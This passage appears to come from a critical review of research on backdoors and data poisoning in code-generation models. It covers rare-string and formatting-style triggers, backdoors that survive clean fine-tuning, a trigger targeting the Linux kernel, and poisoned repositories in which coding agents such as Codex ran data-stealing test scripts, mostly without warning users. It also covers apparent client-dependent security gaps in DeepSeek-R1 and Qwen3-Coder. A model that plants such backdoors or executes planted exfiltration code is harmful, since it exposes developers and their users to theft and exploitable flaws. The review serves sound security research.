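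The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to plant. At the same level of poisoning, 0.1% of the data or about 500,000 documents, the largest model produced the command for 10.5% of prompts containing the string. Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, which is ten times as many as in the experiments with gibberish. One model trained at that level produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts containing the string, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

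These results show that data poisoning can create a backdoor that an ordinary request activates, and that the backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They do not show that 250 documents are enough to make a coding assistant write vulnerable code when triggered, because the payload was still one fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the same method could plant subtle flaws adapted to each codebase.

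### Inheriting a backdoor through clean fine-tuning

A company can also acquire a backdoor without training on poisoned data itself. Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else has published, and if that model has a backdoor, the fine-tuned version may keep it.

*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a study presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, tested this with code encoders. An encoder such as CodeBERT turns code into numbers that represent its content, and developers build other tools on it. The attacker poisons and publishes an encoder, which a user then fine-tunes on clean data. Across three encoders and three software engineering tasks, the average attack success rate was as high as 91.62%, while ordinary performance fell by 1.26%. Existing defences did not warn users when a trigger appeared in the input.

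Checking the fine-tuning data would not have helped these users, because that data was clean. The experiment shows that an attacker can control the output of a tool built on a poisoned encoder. But encoders don't generate code, so it does not show that a code-generation model would keep producing a chosen vulnerability after someone else fine-tuned it. Together with the weakening that Souly and colleagues observed, the experiment suggests that clean training has no single predictable effect on a backdoor.

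### Poisoned repositories and unaltered models

Researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks on repositories, the folders in which developers keep a project's code and its history. The attacker changes the project, and a coding agent encounters the malicious files as it works. The model and its training data can both be clean.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured the danger with a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). They planted data-stealing scripts in copies of 20 real open-source projects, then gave an agent one of four ordinary tasks. The main experiment ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.4, 1,920 times. They counted an attack as successful when the stolen data reached a server they controlled, and separately recorded whether the agent warned the user.

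| Task | Data stolen | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The user's choice of task made a large difference. The malicious code was in a configuration file for installation and in a test file for the other tasks. Agents running tests tended to treat the test file as something to execute, while agents installing a project more often inspected the configuration file first. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions increased the share of runs with a warning from 10.5% to 14.8%, but warnings often came too late, and the share with stolen data barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.3%.

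The attack's success also depended on the agent harness, the software that assembles the model's context and executes its actions. In runs of the test task without extra instructions, the attack succeeded 44.7% of the time when GPT-5.4 ran in Codex and 13.1% when it ran in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. OpenCode also completed fewer tasks overall, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent did less.

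These attacks need no backdoor, and some of them hardly depend on the model's judgement. A data-stealing script in a test file also works against a person who runs the tests without reading them. Zhu and colleagues let the agents act without asking for approval, so their figures do not apply to a developer who checks each command. The figures are still a useful baseline because they show that an attacker who can change a repository can already do serious damage to users of unaltered models.

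### When the attacker changes both the repository and the model

An attacker can also put a backdoor in a model and later plant its trigger in a repository. In tests by Syros and colleagues, agents came across a nonsense string that served as the trigger. This resembles prompt injection because the attacker adds text to the context, but the text doesn't have to tell the model to do anything. The harmful behaviour is already in the weights, and the string only activates it.

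In their rare-string experiments, Hu and colleagues placed the string in material such as a support ticket, a chat message or a log extract, next to a harmless request. The poisoned models sometimes responded with the attacker's command, while the clean models never did. In CIPR, by contrast, the planted files had to contain the malicious code, because the model had no hidden behaviour to activate.

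A filter that looks for suspicious instructions could miss a backdoor's trigger string, although one that looks for unusual characters might catch it. Deleting the string protects the current request but leaves the backdoor in the model, so the attacker can plant the string again elsewhere. Replacing the model with a clean one makes the string harmless wherever it appears, but it doesn't protect the user from malicious scripts or instructions in the same repository.

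## How reliably does code formatting work as a trigger?

A formatter is a program that rearranges the spaces and line breaks in source code so that every file in a project has the same layout. It doesn't change what the code does. For example, two formatters might lay out the same function header like this:

```python
def create_invoice(customer, address, items,
                   discount_code):
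```

```python
def create_invoice(
    customer, address, items, discount_code
):
```

Python treats the formatted and unformatted versions of a file as the same program, but a language model receives different tokens for each because spaces and line breaks are part of its input. If the developer's editor runs a formatter on every save, the whole file contains a pattern that a model can learn to recognise.

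Tran and colleagues used code formatting as a trigger in *Poison with Style*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Deleting a line or a comment does not remove such a trigger. Their main experiments used YAPF, an open-source Python formatter that rearranges code even when the original layout broke no rule. They also tried four other styles: Black (another formatter), PEP 8 (Python's official style guide), and Google's and Facebook's published style guides.

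### From a downloaded model to a flawed function

Tran and colleagues illustrate the attack with two invented people, Eve and Alice. Eve publishes a model on Hugging Face and advertises it as a good Python assistant, but the model omits proper input checks when it completes web code in YAPF's style. Alice, who uses the VS Code editor with Continue and a YAPF plug-in, downloads the model. When she asks it to complete the function that handles a sign-up form, it writes code with a flaw that can make the service unavailable. Once the application is online, anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it.

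The attacker has to know the victim's formatting style, and the victim has to choose the attacker's model over the original. The experiments don't measure how often both would happen.

Ordinary models are not very sensitive to formatting. Tran and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct files in each of the five styles and counted the small edits needed to make its output match each style. The counts barely changed with the input file's style. For example, when the input followed PEP 8, the output was about 14 edits away from each of the Google, Facebook and Black styles.

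The attacker therefore fine-tunes the model twice, once to recognise styles in real code and once to tie one style to one kind of flaw. Leaving out the style training weakened the backdoor, but often only slightly. On real code, the attack success rate fell from 90.9% to 87.7% for input validation and from 35.3% to 21.1% for SQL injection, and did not change for cross-site scripting.

### What the tests measured

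Most of the experiments used the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which led a public leaderboard of open code models in May 2025. Tran and colleagues made a separate backdoored version for each of the five CWEs: input validation, path traversal, SQL injection, command injection (outside input becomes part of an operating-system command) and cross-site scripting (outside input becomes active code in a web page).

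These flaws can be hard to see. In one of the paper's examples, a web application is supposed to forward visitors only to a trusted site. The vulnerable version checks that the trusted site's name occurs somewhere in the address, so a hostile address that contains the name also passes. The secure version checks which site the address leads to. Because both versions contain a check, a hurried reviewer could miss the difference.

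For each test, the researchers took a Python file, removed one function and asked the model to write it. Triggered prompts used a file in YAPF's style, and the others used an unformatted file. The researchers put the model's output back into the file and ran CodeQL on the result. The model answered each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next token, so the percentages are shares of prompts.

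There were three kinds of test file:

- about 800 machine-written scripts for each flaw, from the same pool as the training material
- between 170 and 618 real scripts for each flaw, chosen because they do relevant work, such as querying a database
- 1,000 real scripts chosen at random

The table gives the share of outputs that CodeQL flagged for the flaw in question. The original model's figures and the triggered figures beside them come from the same YAPF-formatted files.

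| Flaw | Machine-written, trigger | Relevant real, trigger | Relevant real, no trigger | Relevant real, original model | Random real, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 94.9% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 29.8% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 83.2% |
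| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% |

Tran and colleagues report an average success rate across the five flaws of 87% on machine-written scripts, 73% on relevant real scripts and 38% on random ones. Their abstract gives a rate of 95% for one flaw, input validation, on machine-written scripts. Their summary for lay readers repeats the 95% figure without saying that it applies to one flaw.

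The backdoor works on real code. For input validation, formatting alone raised the share of flagged outputs from 5.8% to 90.9%, while the original model stayed at 3.4% with or without the formatting. SQL injection was the weakest case, with about 60 flagged outputs from 170 relevant scripts and 10 from 1,000 random ones. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen model's safety training. A simpler reason for the result on random scripts is that few of them query a database, so the model seldom had a chance to write a vulnerable query. This would matter little to an attacker, because a database query would look odd in a file that doesn't use a database.

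The 83.2% for cross-site scripting on random scripts is harder to interpret, because the flaw needs code that produces a web page, which most Python scripts don't contain. The backdoored model produced the flaw in more than 800 of the 1,000 scripts, and the original model in none. Many of those completions were probably web functions in files where they didn't belong, and a developer would reject them. Tran and colleagues checked whether triggered completions had the flaw but don't report whether the functions did what the rest of the file needed. Some of the successes in the table may therefore be useless to an attacker.

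### Vulnerable code without the trigger

On relevant real scripts without the trigger, the backdoored model's rate for input validation was 2.4 percentage points higher than the original model's. Tran and colleagues describe the results for the other flaws as similar, but only path traversal fits that description, since the rate for cross-site scripting rose from 1.2% to 9.5% and the rate for SQL injection fell slightly.

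On random scripts without the trigger, the model with the input-validation backdoor produced about 14 flagged outputs in 1,000, and the original model produced none. Someone who ran both models on the same 1,000 files could notice the difference without knowing anything about formatting, though they would not know the cause.

Tran and colleagues also compared the style trigger with a fixed phrase, following the Sleeper Agents experiments. On relevant real scripts, the two were equally effective for input validation and cross-site scripting. The style trigger was much more effective for command injection (80.9% against 46.3%) and SQL injection (35.3% against 2.3%). They think the model recognises a style more easily because it runs through the whole file. The style trigger had a lower false-trigger rate for input validation (5.8% against 13.2%) but a higher one for command injection (3.6%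 against 1.8%).

The attack also worked on other models, though not equally well. On machine-written scripts, the average gap between the triggered and untriggered rates was 73.5 points for Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and 48.6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Tran and colleagues give these gaps as about 60 and 62.4 points in the text of their paper. Their table shows that Llama produced the payload more often than the DeepSeek model for all five flaws, although they write that the attack was less successful on Llama because of its heavy safety training. For SQL injection, the DeepSeek model's rate was only 27.5% with the trigger and 13.8% without it.

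### The cost to ordinary performance

Tran and colleagues measured general programming ability with HumanEval and with MBPP, another set of short Python exercises.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 90.5% |
| Backdoor for input validation | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Backdoor for path traversal | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Backdoor for command injection | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Backdoor for cross-site scripting | 82.9% | 83.9% |
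| Backdoor for SQL injection | 73.8% | 82.0% |

The abstract gives the loss as less than 5% on both HumanEval and MBPP, but the losses averaged 6.0 and 7.6 points, respectively, over the five models. Even the input-validation model, which is the abstract's example, lost 5.4 and 6.9 points. The SQL injection backdoor was the least reliable, and the model with it also had the largest loss on HumanEval, solving about 19 fewer of the 164 problems than the original model did.

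A user who tried the model on a few tasks would probably not notice a loss of five points. Running a standard benchmark on both models would reveal the loss, which is a problem for the attacker, who is advertising the altered model as high-performing.

### Does the model recognise YAPF, or just tidy code?

The trigger is supposed to be one particular style. In the notation of the opening section, the false-trigger rate covers all code outside the set $C_s$, which includes code in Black's or Google's style. But the untriggered prompts in these experiments were always unformatted. What Tran and colleagues measured was

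$$\Pr[\text{payload} \mid c \text{ is unformatted}]$$

The low false-trigger rates don't show how often the backdoor would trigger for a developer who uses Black. A model that wrote vulnerable code for every neatly formatted file would score just as well on this test as one that responded only to YAPF.

The experiment with all five styles doesn't settle this. Tran and colleagues made separate backdoored models for the different styles, then tested each with its own trigger style and with unformatted code. Each style worked as a trigger, but YAPF produced the fewest false triggers. For command injection on machine-written scripts, the results were:

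| Trigger style | With the trigger | Unformatted |
|---|---|---|
| YAPF | 93.0% | 24.4% |
| Black | 84.6% | 48.4% |
| Facebook | 80.2% | 48.4% |
| PEP 8 | 84.1% | 52.2% |
| Google | 84.1% | 54.3% |

The original model's rate on the unformatted scripts was 18.1%, so most of these backdoors activated far too often on code without the trigger. Tran and colleagues had found that YAPF's layout was the most distinctive, which would make it the easiest to tell apart from unformatted code. Programmers follow much of PEP 8 out of habit, so unformatted code may already look a lot like it. This is a problem for the attacker because the more a style resembles ordinary code, the more often the backdoor activates by mistake.

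In the closest thing to a test with rival styles, the researchers changed between one and five of YAPF's settings at random and reformatted the test scripts. They used a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat. For input validation, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 97% to about 91%, and it fell further as they changed more settings. After more training to make the backdoor tolerate such changes, the rate stayed between 98.3% and 98.9%.

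Tran and colleagues present the 91% rate as robustness, which is accurate if the victim has adjusted a few settings. But it is also a false-trigger rate for similar styles, because code with altered settings no longer exactly matches the trigger style. The backdoor could therefore activate for many developers the attacker never meant to reach.

It is unclear which style the trigger was. Tran and colleagues treat YAPF and PEP 8 as different styles, yet write that they used YAPF in its default configuration, which is pep8 according to YAPF's documentation. Their results for the two differ, so they presumably used different settings, perhaps YAPF's built-in style called yapf.

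### Layout and structure

Ye and colleagues reject spacing and line breaks as triggers because formatters would erase them, which is a problem for an attacker who plants unusual spacing in someone else's code. In *Poison with Style*, however, the formatter creates the trigger, so whether a formatter helps or hinders the attack depends on which style it applies.

Ye and colleagues instead used rare ways of writing the same logic, such as a `while` loop where most programmers would write a `for` loop. Formatters don't change these. People looking for the altered examples found 42% to 50% of them, compared with 92% to 100% of examples with dead code (inserted code that has no effect).

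They also tested a defence that converts all the code to a single style. They used CodeBERT, which is far smaller than the models in *Poison with Style*, and without the defence the attack succeeded 89.1% of the time.

| Pattern the defender imposed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A rival to the trigger pattern | 7.2% |
| An unrelated pattern | 89.0% |
| The trigger pattern itself | 99.2% |

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could therefore make things worse by standardising the code. Tran and colleagues did not test what happens when a different formatter, such as Black, rewrites the file before the model receives it. If their backdoor responds to one particular style, reformatting should disable it. If it responds to tidy code in general, reformatting would change nothing for developers who already use a formatter and would trigger the backdoor for those who don't.

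### One analyser for labelling and scoring

Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to sort the training scripts into vulnerable and secure ones, to confirm that the real test scripts were secure, and to decide which outputs counted as successes. They argue that using one tool throughout avoids bias between tools. But it also means that they trained the model to write code that CodeQL flags, then measured how often CodeQL flagged its output.

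An output counts as a success whenever CodeQL flags it, even if nobody could exploit the flaw. Tran and colleagues did not try to exploit the flagged programs, so the number of usable vulnerabilities is unknown. CodeQL also misses real flaws, and outputs with missed flaws count as secure. The same problem affected the training examples labelled secure. An analyser can miss most of the flaws in generated code, as the earlier comparison of CodeQL with human readers showed, so the untriggered rates may be too low.

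The success rates include only vulnerabilities that CodeQL can detect, so a team that runs the same CodeQL checks on its code before release would get a warning about each one.

Other analysers may miss these flaws. Tran and colleagues ran CodeShield, a tool from Meta, on vulnerable outputs from the smaller CodeQwen model. It detected none of the input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting flaws. It detected 74.1% of the command injection flaws that the model wrote with the trigger and 73.8% of those it wrote without it. They report no figure for SQL injection.

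CodeShield missed flaws in untriggered outputs as often as in triggered ones, so the result reflects which kinds of flaw the tool can detect, not any extra concealment by the backdoor. Tran and colleagues nonetheless take it as evidence that the attack is stealthy.

### The template and the hidden sentence

Tran and colleagues call it costly and impractical for an attacker to modify a developer's prompt or its template, yet the attacker in their paper publishes a prompt template along with the model. The attack is still passive, because the developer installs the template voluntarily and the attacker does nothing afterwards. But the developer has to use the attacker's template as well as the model, and the experiments don't show how well the backdoor would work with an assistant's standard template.

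Before it writes any code, the backdoored model also writes a sentence about whether the file follows the trigger style. The idea comes from Sleeper Agents, where the model also reasoned before acting. With that sentence in its context, the model can base the code on an explicit statement about the style as well as on thousands of scattered spaces and line breaks. The assistant then discards the sentence and shows only the code, so the developer doesn't see it.

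Whether the trigger stays secret therefore depends on the software around the model. Someone who runs the model directly, or logs its complete output, would see it remark on the file's formatting and name the style when the backdoor activates. An assistant that inserted the complete output would put that remark into the developer's file.

### What the defences did

Tran and colleagues first tried asking for secure code. They added instructions to validate inputs, use trusted libraries and so on, then reran the machine-written tests on the 32-billion-weight models. No triggered rate changed by more than 0.4 points. The untriggered rates barely changed either, with command injection at 24.4% without the instructions and 24.9% with them. The instructions were general advice and did not name the specific weakness.

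SVEN, a method that adds learned numbers to the prompt to steer a model towards secure code, cut the attack's success rate to about 20%. However, the share of outputs that compiled also fell, from 99% to 53%, and Tran and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to this. Broken code probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because if the failures had affected secure and vulnerable outputs equally, the success rate would still have been roughly 36% to 50%, depending on the flaw. Even so, few developers would accept an assistant whose code fails to compile almost half the time.

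The other defences change the weights. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored versions of the smaller CodeQwen model on about 8,000 secure scripts. They separately applied BEEAR, which looks for the internal changes a trigger might cause and trains the model to behave safely despite them. The table gives the triggered rates on machine-written scripts.

| Flaw | No defence | After fine-tuning | After BEEAR |
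|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Path traversal | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Command injection | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% |

Tran and colleagues write that the backdoor's rate of producing vulnerable code stayed above 75% after fine-tuning and above 80% for every flaw after BEEAR. Neither statement is true of SQL injection, where fine-tuning lowered the rate by 12 points and BEEAR by 15. The backdoor still produced vulnerable code most of the time, so both defences failed there too, but less completely than they suggest.

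Fine-tuning on secure scripts also raised the rate of command injection flaws without the trigger, from 22.3% to 41.6%. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned on secure scripts in all five styles. The rate of input validation flaws fell from 97.6% to 88.6% with the trigger but rose from 2.8% to 20.5% without it, so this defence left developers with unformatted code worse off. The command injection figures are identical in the two fine-tuning experiments, at 82.3% and 41.6%, so one pair may be a copying error.

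BEEAR is designed for models that a trigger makes unsafe in conversation, and Tran and colleagues used its original data and settings. They tested it only on the smaller model because it takes so much computing power. They suggest that it failed because formatted and unformatted files produce almost the same internal states. They base this on two-dimensional plots of the larger model's internal states, which show no separation between the two kinds of file in the early layers and a slight one after the sixteenth layer. But the model writes different code for the two kinds of file, so it must represent the difference somewhere, and a two-dimensional plot can easily fail to show it.

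### How common is the trigger style?

Tran and colleagues reviewed the contribution rules of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, leaving out those that contain no code or accept no contributions. They found that 68% enforce a code style. This suggests that consistent formatting is normal in such projects, but not that any one style is common. They also cite a combined total of more than 4.7 million users for the Black and YAPF formatter plug-ins for VS Code.

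No single tool for checking or formatting Python dominates. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,094 GitHub projects that use at least one of five such tools. About 37% used Ruff and 24% used Black. The researchers chose the five tools partly for their popularity, and YAPF was not among them.

Projects that use the same formatter may still format their code differently. Yang and colleagues found that 81.5% of projects using Black set their own maximum line length, even though Black has few options. This setting decides where long lines break, so it can change the layout of a whole file. In *Nobody writes 79-character Python anymore*, Sheffield (2026) looked at 4,847 popular Python repositories and found that about half had no line-length setting. Among the 1,905 that specified a number, 28% chose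 120 characters, 23% chose 88 and 18% chose 100. Only about 10% chose 79 or 80, even though PEP 8 recommends 79.

An attacker who wants to reach as many developers as possible would therefore gain little from a backdoor that responded only to YAPF with one exact set of options. For an attacker targeting one developer, a backdoor that responds to that developer's style is enough, but these experiments don't show how many other people's formatted code would also activate it.

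## Can the project or its owner be the trigger?

Thousands of unrelated projects may share a formatting style, but an attacker might want vulnerable code in only one operating system or one company's products. A prompt may identify the project or its owner through folder names, copyright lines or a description of the client the code is for.

A security company has planted a backdoor that responds to one project, and it worked almost perfectly in the company's own tests. Other companies have found that some released models write less secure code for certain clients. Those differences are much smaller than the planted backdoor's effect, and nobody has shown that they are deliberate.

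### A backdoor for the Linux kernel

Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor that targets the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The security company AISLE put the same backdoor into five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, using an adapter for each model. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

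When a user asks an altered model to fix a security flaw in the kernel, it fixes the flaw and adds a line that writes a harmless message to the system log. In any other project, it only fixes the flaw. The attack uses no secret word. According to Mada, the model recognizes the kernel by its file paths and coding style. Schuster and colleagues' targeted attack instead relied on a particular piece of text from the target project's files.

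Mada tested each model on 941 prompts. Each prompt contained a bug report, the vulnerable source code and an instruction to patch it.

| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Extra line added |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel files whose paths appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

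All five models had these same results. They also applied the correct fix every time, and the original models never added the line.

The third row includes code from FreeBSD and OpenBSD, whose kernels do much the same job as Linux and are also written in C. This similarity makes this row a harder test of false triggers than the one in *Poison with Style*, which compared formatted code only with unformatted code.

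### How much do the perfect scores prove?

The 463 prompts in the second row came from only four kernel files. Prompts from one file have the same path and may have much else in common, so they are not 463 separate tests of whether the model recognises unfamiliar kernel code. If we count each file as one test, the backdoor succeeded four times out of four. A backdoor that worked in only 47% of kernel files would still do that about 5% of the time:

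$$0.47^4 \approx 0.05$$

Mada also writes that the result on these four files held across nine parts of the kernel, including cryptography and sound. But the files are in the directories for file systems, device drivers, memory management and networking, so they can cover only four of those nine parts.

The absence of false triggers has a similar limit. The last two rows of the table contain 328 prompts. If we treat them as independent, the highest false-trigger rate $p$ that is compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is given by

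$$(1-p)^{328} = 0.05$$

which makes $p$ about 0.9%. At that rate, 10,000 patches to other projects would contain about 90 stray lines. The true rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to show it. The 162 prompts with similar code would, on their own, allow a rate of about 1.8%.

It is also unclear how much the backdoor depends on the file path. Both of Mada's example patches change short functions with generic names, such as `fs_update`, under the path of a real kernel file. If most of the test prompts were like this, the path may have been the main clue that the code belonged to the kernel. Mada reports no tests of kernel code without its path, or of other code under a kernel path. A developer whose editor leaves the path out of the prompt might therefore never trigger the backdoor.

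The payload was always the same line, which is easier for a model to learn than a real vulnerability. Mada says attackers could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities, but this experiment didn't test that.

Mada predicts that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is fixed will approve the patch. The study included no reviewers, though, and an unrelated log message would be fairly conspicuous in a ten-line patch. Mada also says the extra line is never the first in a function, but it is the first in one of the two published examples.

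AISLE sells security software that works with open-weight models on a customer's own machines, and Mada's article ends by advertising it. Still, the basic result is plausible, because Hu and colleagues had already made a model respond to folder paths containing a company's name.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive clients

Some released models also write different code depending on who it is for. One is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether the model wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

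The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. One version mentioned no client, and each of the others described a client unrelated to the tasks, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 responses, and another language model scored the security of each response from 1 to 5. They ran DeepSeek-R1 directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own app could not have affected the results.

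In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the client was not described. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, which is about 43% higher, though CrowdStrike rounds this to "almost 50%". The code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong.

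CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each version of the system prompt. If the responses were independent, a gap of at least 8.2 points between two groups of that size would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers could compare 120 descriptions with the baseline, so they should expect three or four such gaps even if the client made no difference. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for multiple comparisons. The overall pattern is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone, because several of the significant effects involved subjects that the researchers had expected to matter.

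The language model that scored the responses is another possible source of error. A person checked 85 of the responses and found the model 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes would tend to hide a gap rather than create one. However, code for a Tibetan bank may contain the word "Tibet", and the scoring model could have its own bias about that word.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The result had a working sign-up form and an admin panel, but no login protection, so anyone could see the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The flaws in code for a football fan club were much less serious. The Uyghur prompt contained several sensitive terms at once, so this experiment can't show which of them mattered.

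CrowdStrike's report contains no response from DeepSeek.

### Qwen3-Coder and the US defence contractor

In May 2026, the US government contractor Booz Allen ran similar tests on four Chinese models and an American one, and published the results as *What's in America's Code?*. When Booz Allen stated in the prompt that the code was for the US government, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, and Kimi K2.5's did not change. The score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18%.

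The 130% is an increase in a score, not in the share of programs with a vulnerability. It may also be based on few programs. The models refused so many requests that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs, an average of fewer than eight for each combination of the five models and 27 versions of the system prompt.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a case study by the company Hirundo, reports a larger test of Qwen3-Coder. The model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was for a US defence contractor. SecurityWeek covered the result in October in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026).

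Hirundo asked the model to build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the description of the client in the system prompt. Users of the service could register, log in and store private text. The model built 190 apps for each client and 190 for each of two neutral prompts, one with no client and one with a football fan club. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each app and attacks it. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked, which is more conclusive than a language model's opinion of the code.

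The 19% is a relative difference. The absolute difference was 11 percentage points, according to the rates in the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

| Problem | Client | Compared with | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable | US defence contractor, 70% | Chinese defence contractor, 59% | 11 points | 19% |
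| Hackable despite a request for secure code | US defence contractor, 74% | Neutral, 59% | 15 points | 27% |
| Any user can read everyone's private text | Hong Kong democracy group, nearly half | Neutral, about a third | About 10 points | 28% |

The relative gaps are Luria's and presumably use unrounded rates. The second row is based on only 70 apps for each prompt.

Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that none of the three gaps is due to chance. But the size of even the first gap is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 20.6 points, assuming the comparison included all 190 apps for each client, so the client could make almost no difference or a large one.

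The three rows also make three different comparisons. Hirundo had many to choose from, because it tested several clients, two kinds of problem and two versions of the instructions, and some comparisons would probably show a gap by chance. It also picked this task because the gap was clearest there in a small trial of 11 tasks. If Hirundo built new apps for the main test, picking the task this way would not have inflated the gap measured on it. The gap on other tasks could still be smaller or absent.

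Hirundo then trained a copy of the model to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The three gaps were no longer significant in this copy, which Hirundo publishes. In another comparison, though, the copy still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral client.

Hirundo ran the model itself, so the output depended on the prompt, the weights and some random choice. If the apps consistently get worse when one phrase in the prompt changes, the weights must be responsible for that response. Luria presents the experiment as the first proof that the vulnerability is in the model's weights, but CrowdStrike's tests on the unfiltered DeepSeek-R1 had the same implication. Neither experiment shows how the weights came to be that way, and Hirundo acknowledges that it can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

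By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no response from Alibaba's Qwen team and no independent replication.

These companies all described the client in the system prompt. They did not test whether a copyright line or folder name in the user's own code would have the same effect. A general phrase such as "a US defense contractor" was enough to get a result, so they did not need a real client's name.

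### Sabotage, side effect or chance?

Somebody could have planted these gaps, or they could come from chance, how the researchers worded their prompts, or an unintended effect of training.

The wording of the prompts matters because they can differ in more than the client's nationality. For example, a model might write a more elaborate app for a defence contractor than for a football club, which would leave more room for mistakes. In some of its tests, Booz Allen compared a neutral engineer, described in two short sentences, with an American engineer who worked on classified systems and had to follow several named security standards. Luria's comparison of US and Chinese contractors is better controlled because both clients are in the same business.

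An independent team could check whether chance or wording caused the gap by choosing its comparisons in advance and using many tasks and several descriptions of each client. The clients could include a French defence contractor and an American bakery. If the gap disappeared, or appeared for defence contractors of every nationality, there would be no need to assume the model was biased against the US.

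CrowdStrike's favoured explanation is a side effect of training. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. The model could then have learned to associate names such as Falun Gong with bad things in general, which could have affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

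The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) summarises earlier results from CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek also wrote more flawed code for the Islamic State. A general association with disfavoured groups would explain this more easily than a plan to sabotage China's political opponents. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP. A saboteur would want the code to work, because a developer is unlikely to deploy a program that doesn't run.

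The best test would be to train two copies of one model, with and without the political material, and compare their code. Hirundo's experiment approximates this in reverse, by using extra training to remove the model's politics, but that training may have changed other things too. A useful control would be a third copy given a similar amount of training to remove something unrelated. If the gap closed there too, the political training might not have been the cause.

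A planted backdoor would usually produce a larger gap than the roughly 8 to 15 points found for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder in the CrowdStrike and Hirundo tests. The input validation backdoor in *Poison with Style* had a gap of about 85 points on relevant real scripts. But deliberate backdoors sometimes work badly, so the size of the gap can't establish whether a backdoor was planted. Tran and colleagues' SQL injection backdoor in a smaller DeepSeek model had a gap of only about 14 points.

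It would be more suspicious if a model repeatedly put the same kind of flaw into otherwise sound code for one client, across many unrelated tasks, and stopped when a similar client replaced the first. Even that would not prove intent, for which investigators would probably need the training data, the developer's internal records or testimony from someone involved.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

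Harmful associations can arise by accident. *Securing Code Understanding* looked for these "natural backdoors" in models trained on clean data. The term stretches the usual definition of a backdoor, since no attacker chose the trigger.

Suppose that, in a training set, most functions with a variable called `retry` happen to have a bug. A model trained on that set may learn to report a bug whenever the name appears, even in correct code. The name then works like a trigger, and a programmer can use it without knowing that it has any effect.

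In *Securing Code Understanding*, researchers used an automated search across 44 combinations of models, tasks and target answers to find short token sequences that pushed a model towards a particular answer. Natural backdoors, which nobody had planted, were common, including in large models such as StarCoder and GPT-3.5. They were less effective than planted ones, but the model's internal representations of inputs containing their triggers were harder to distinguish from those of clean inputs. Bias in the training data was one cause, while the training procedure had little effect.

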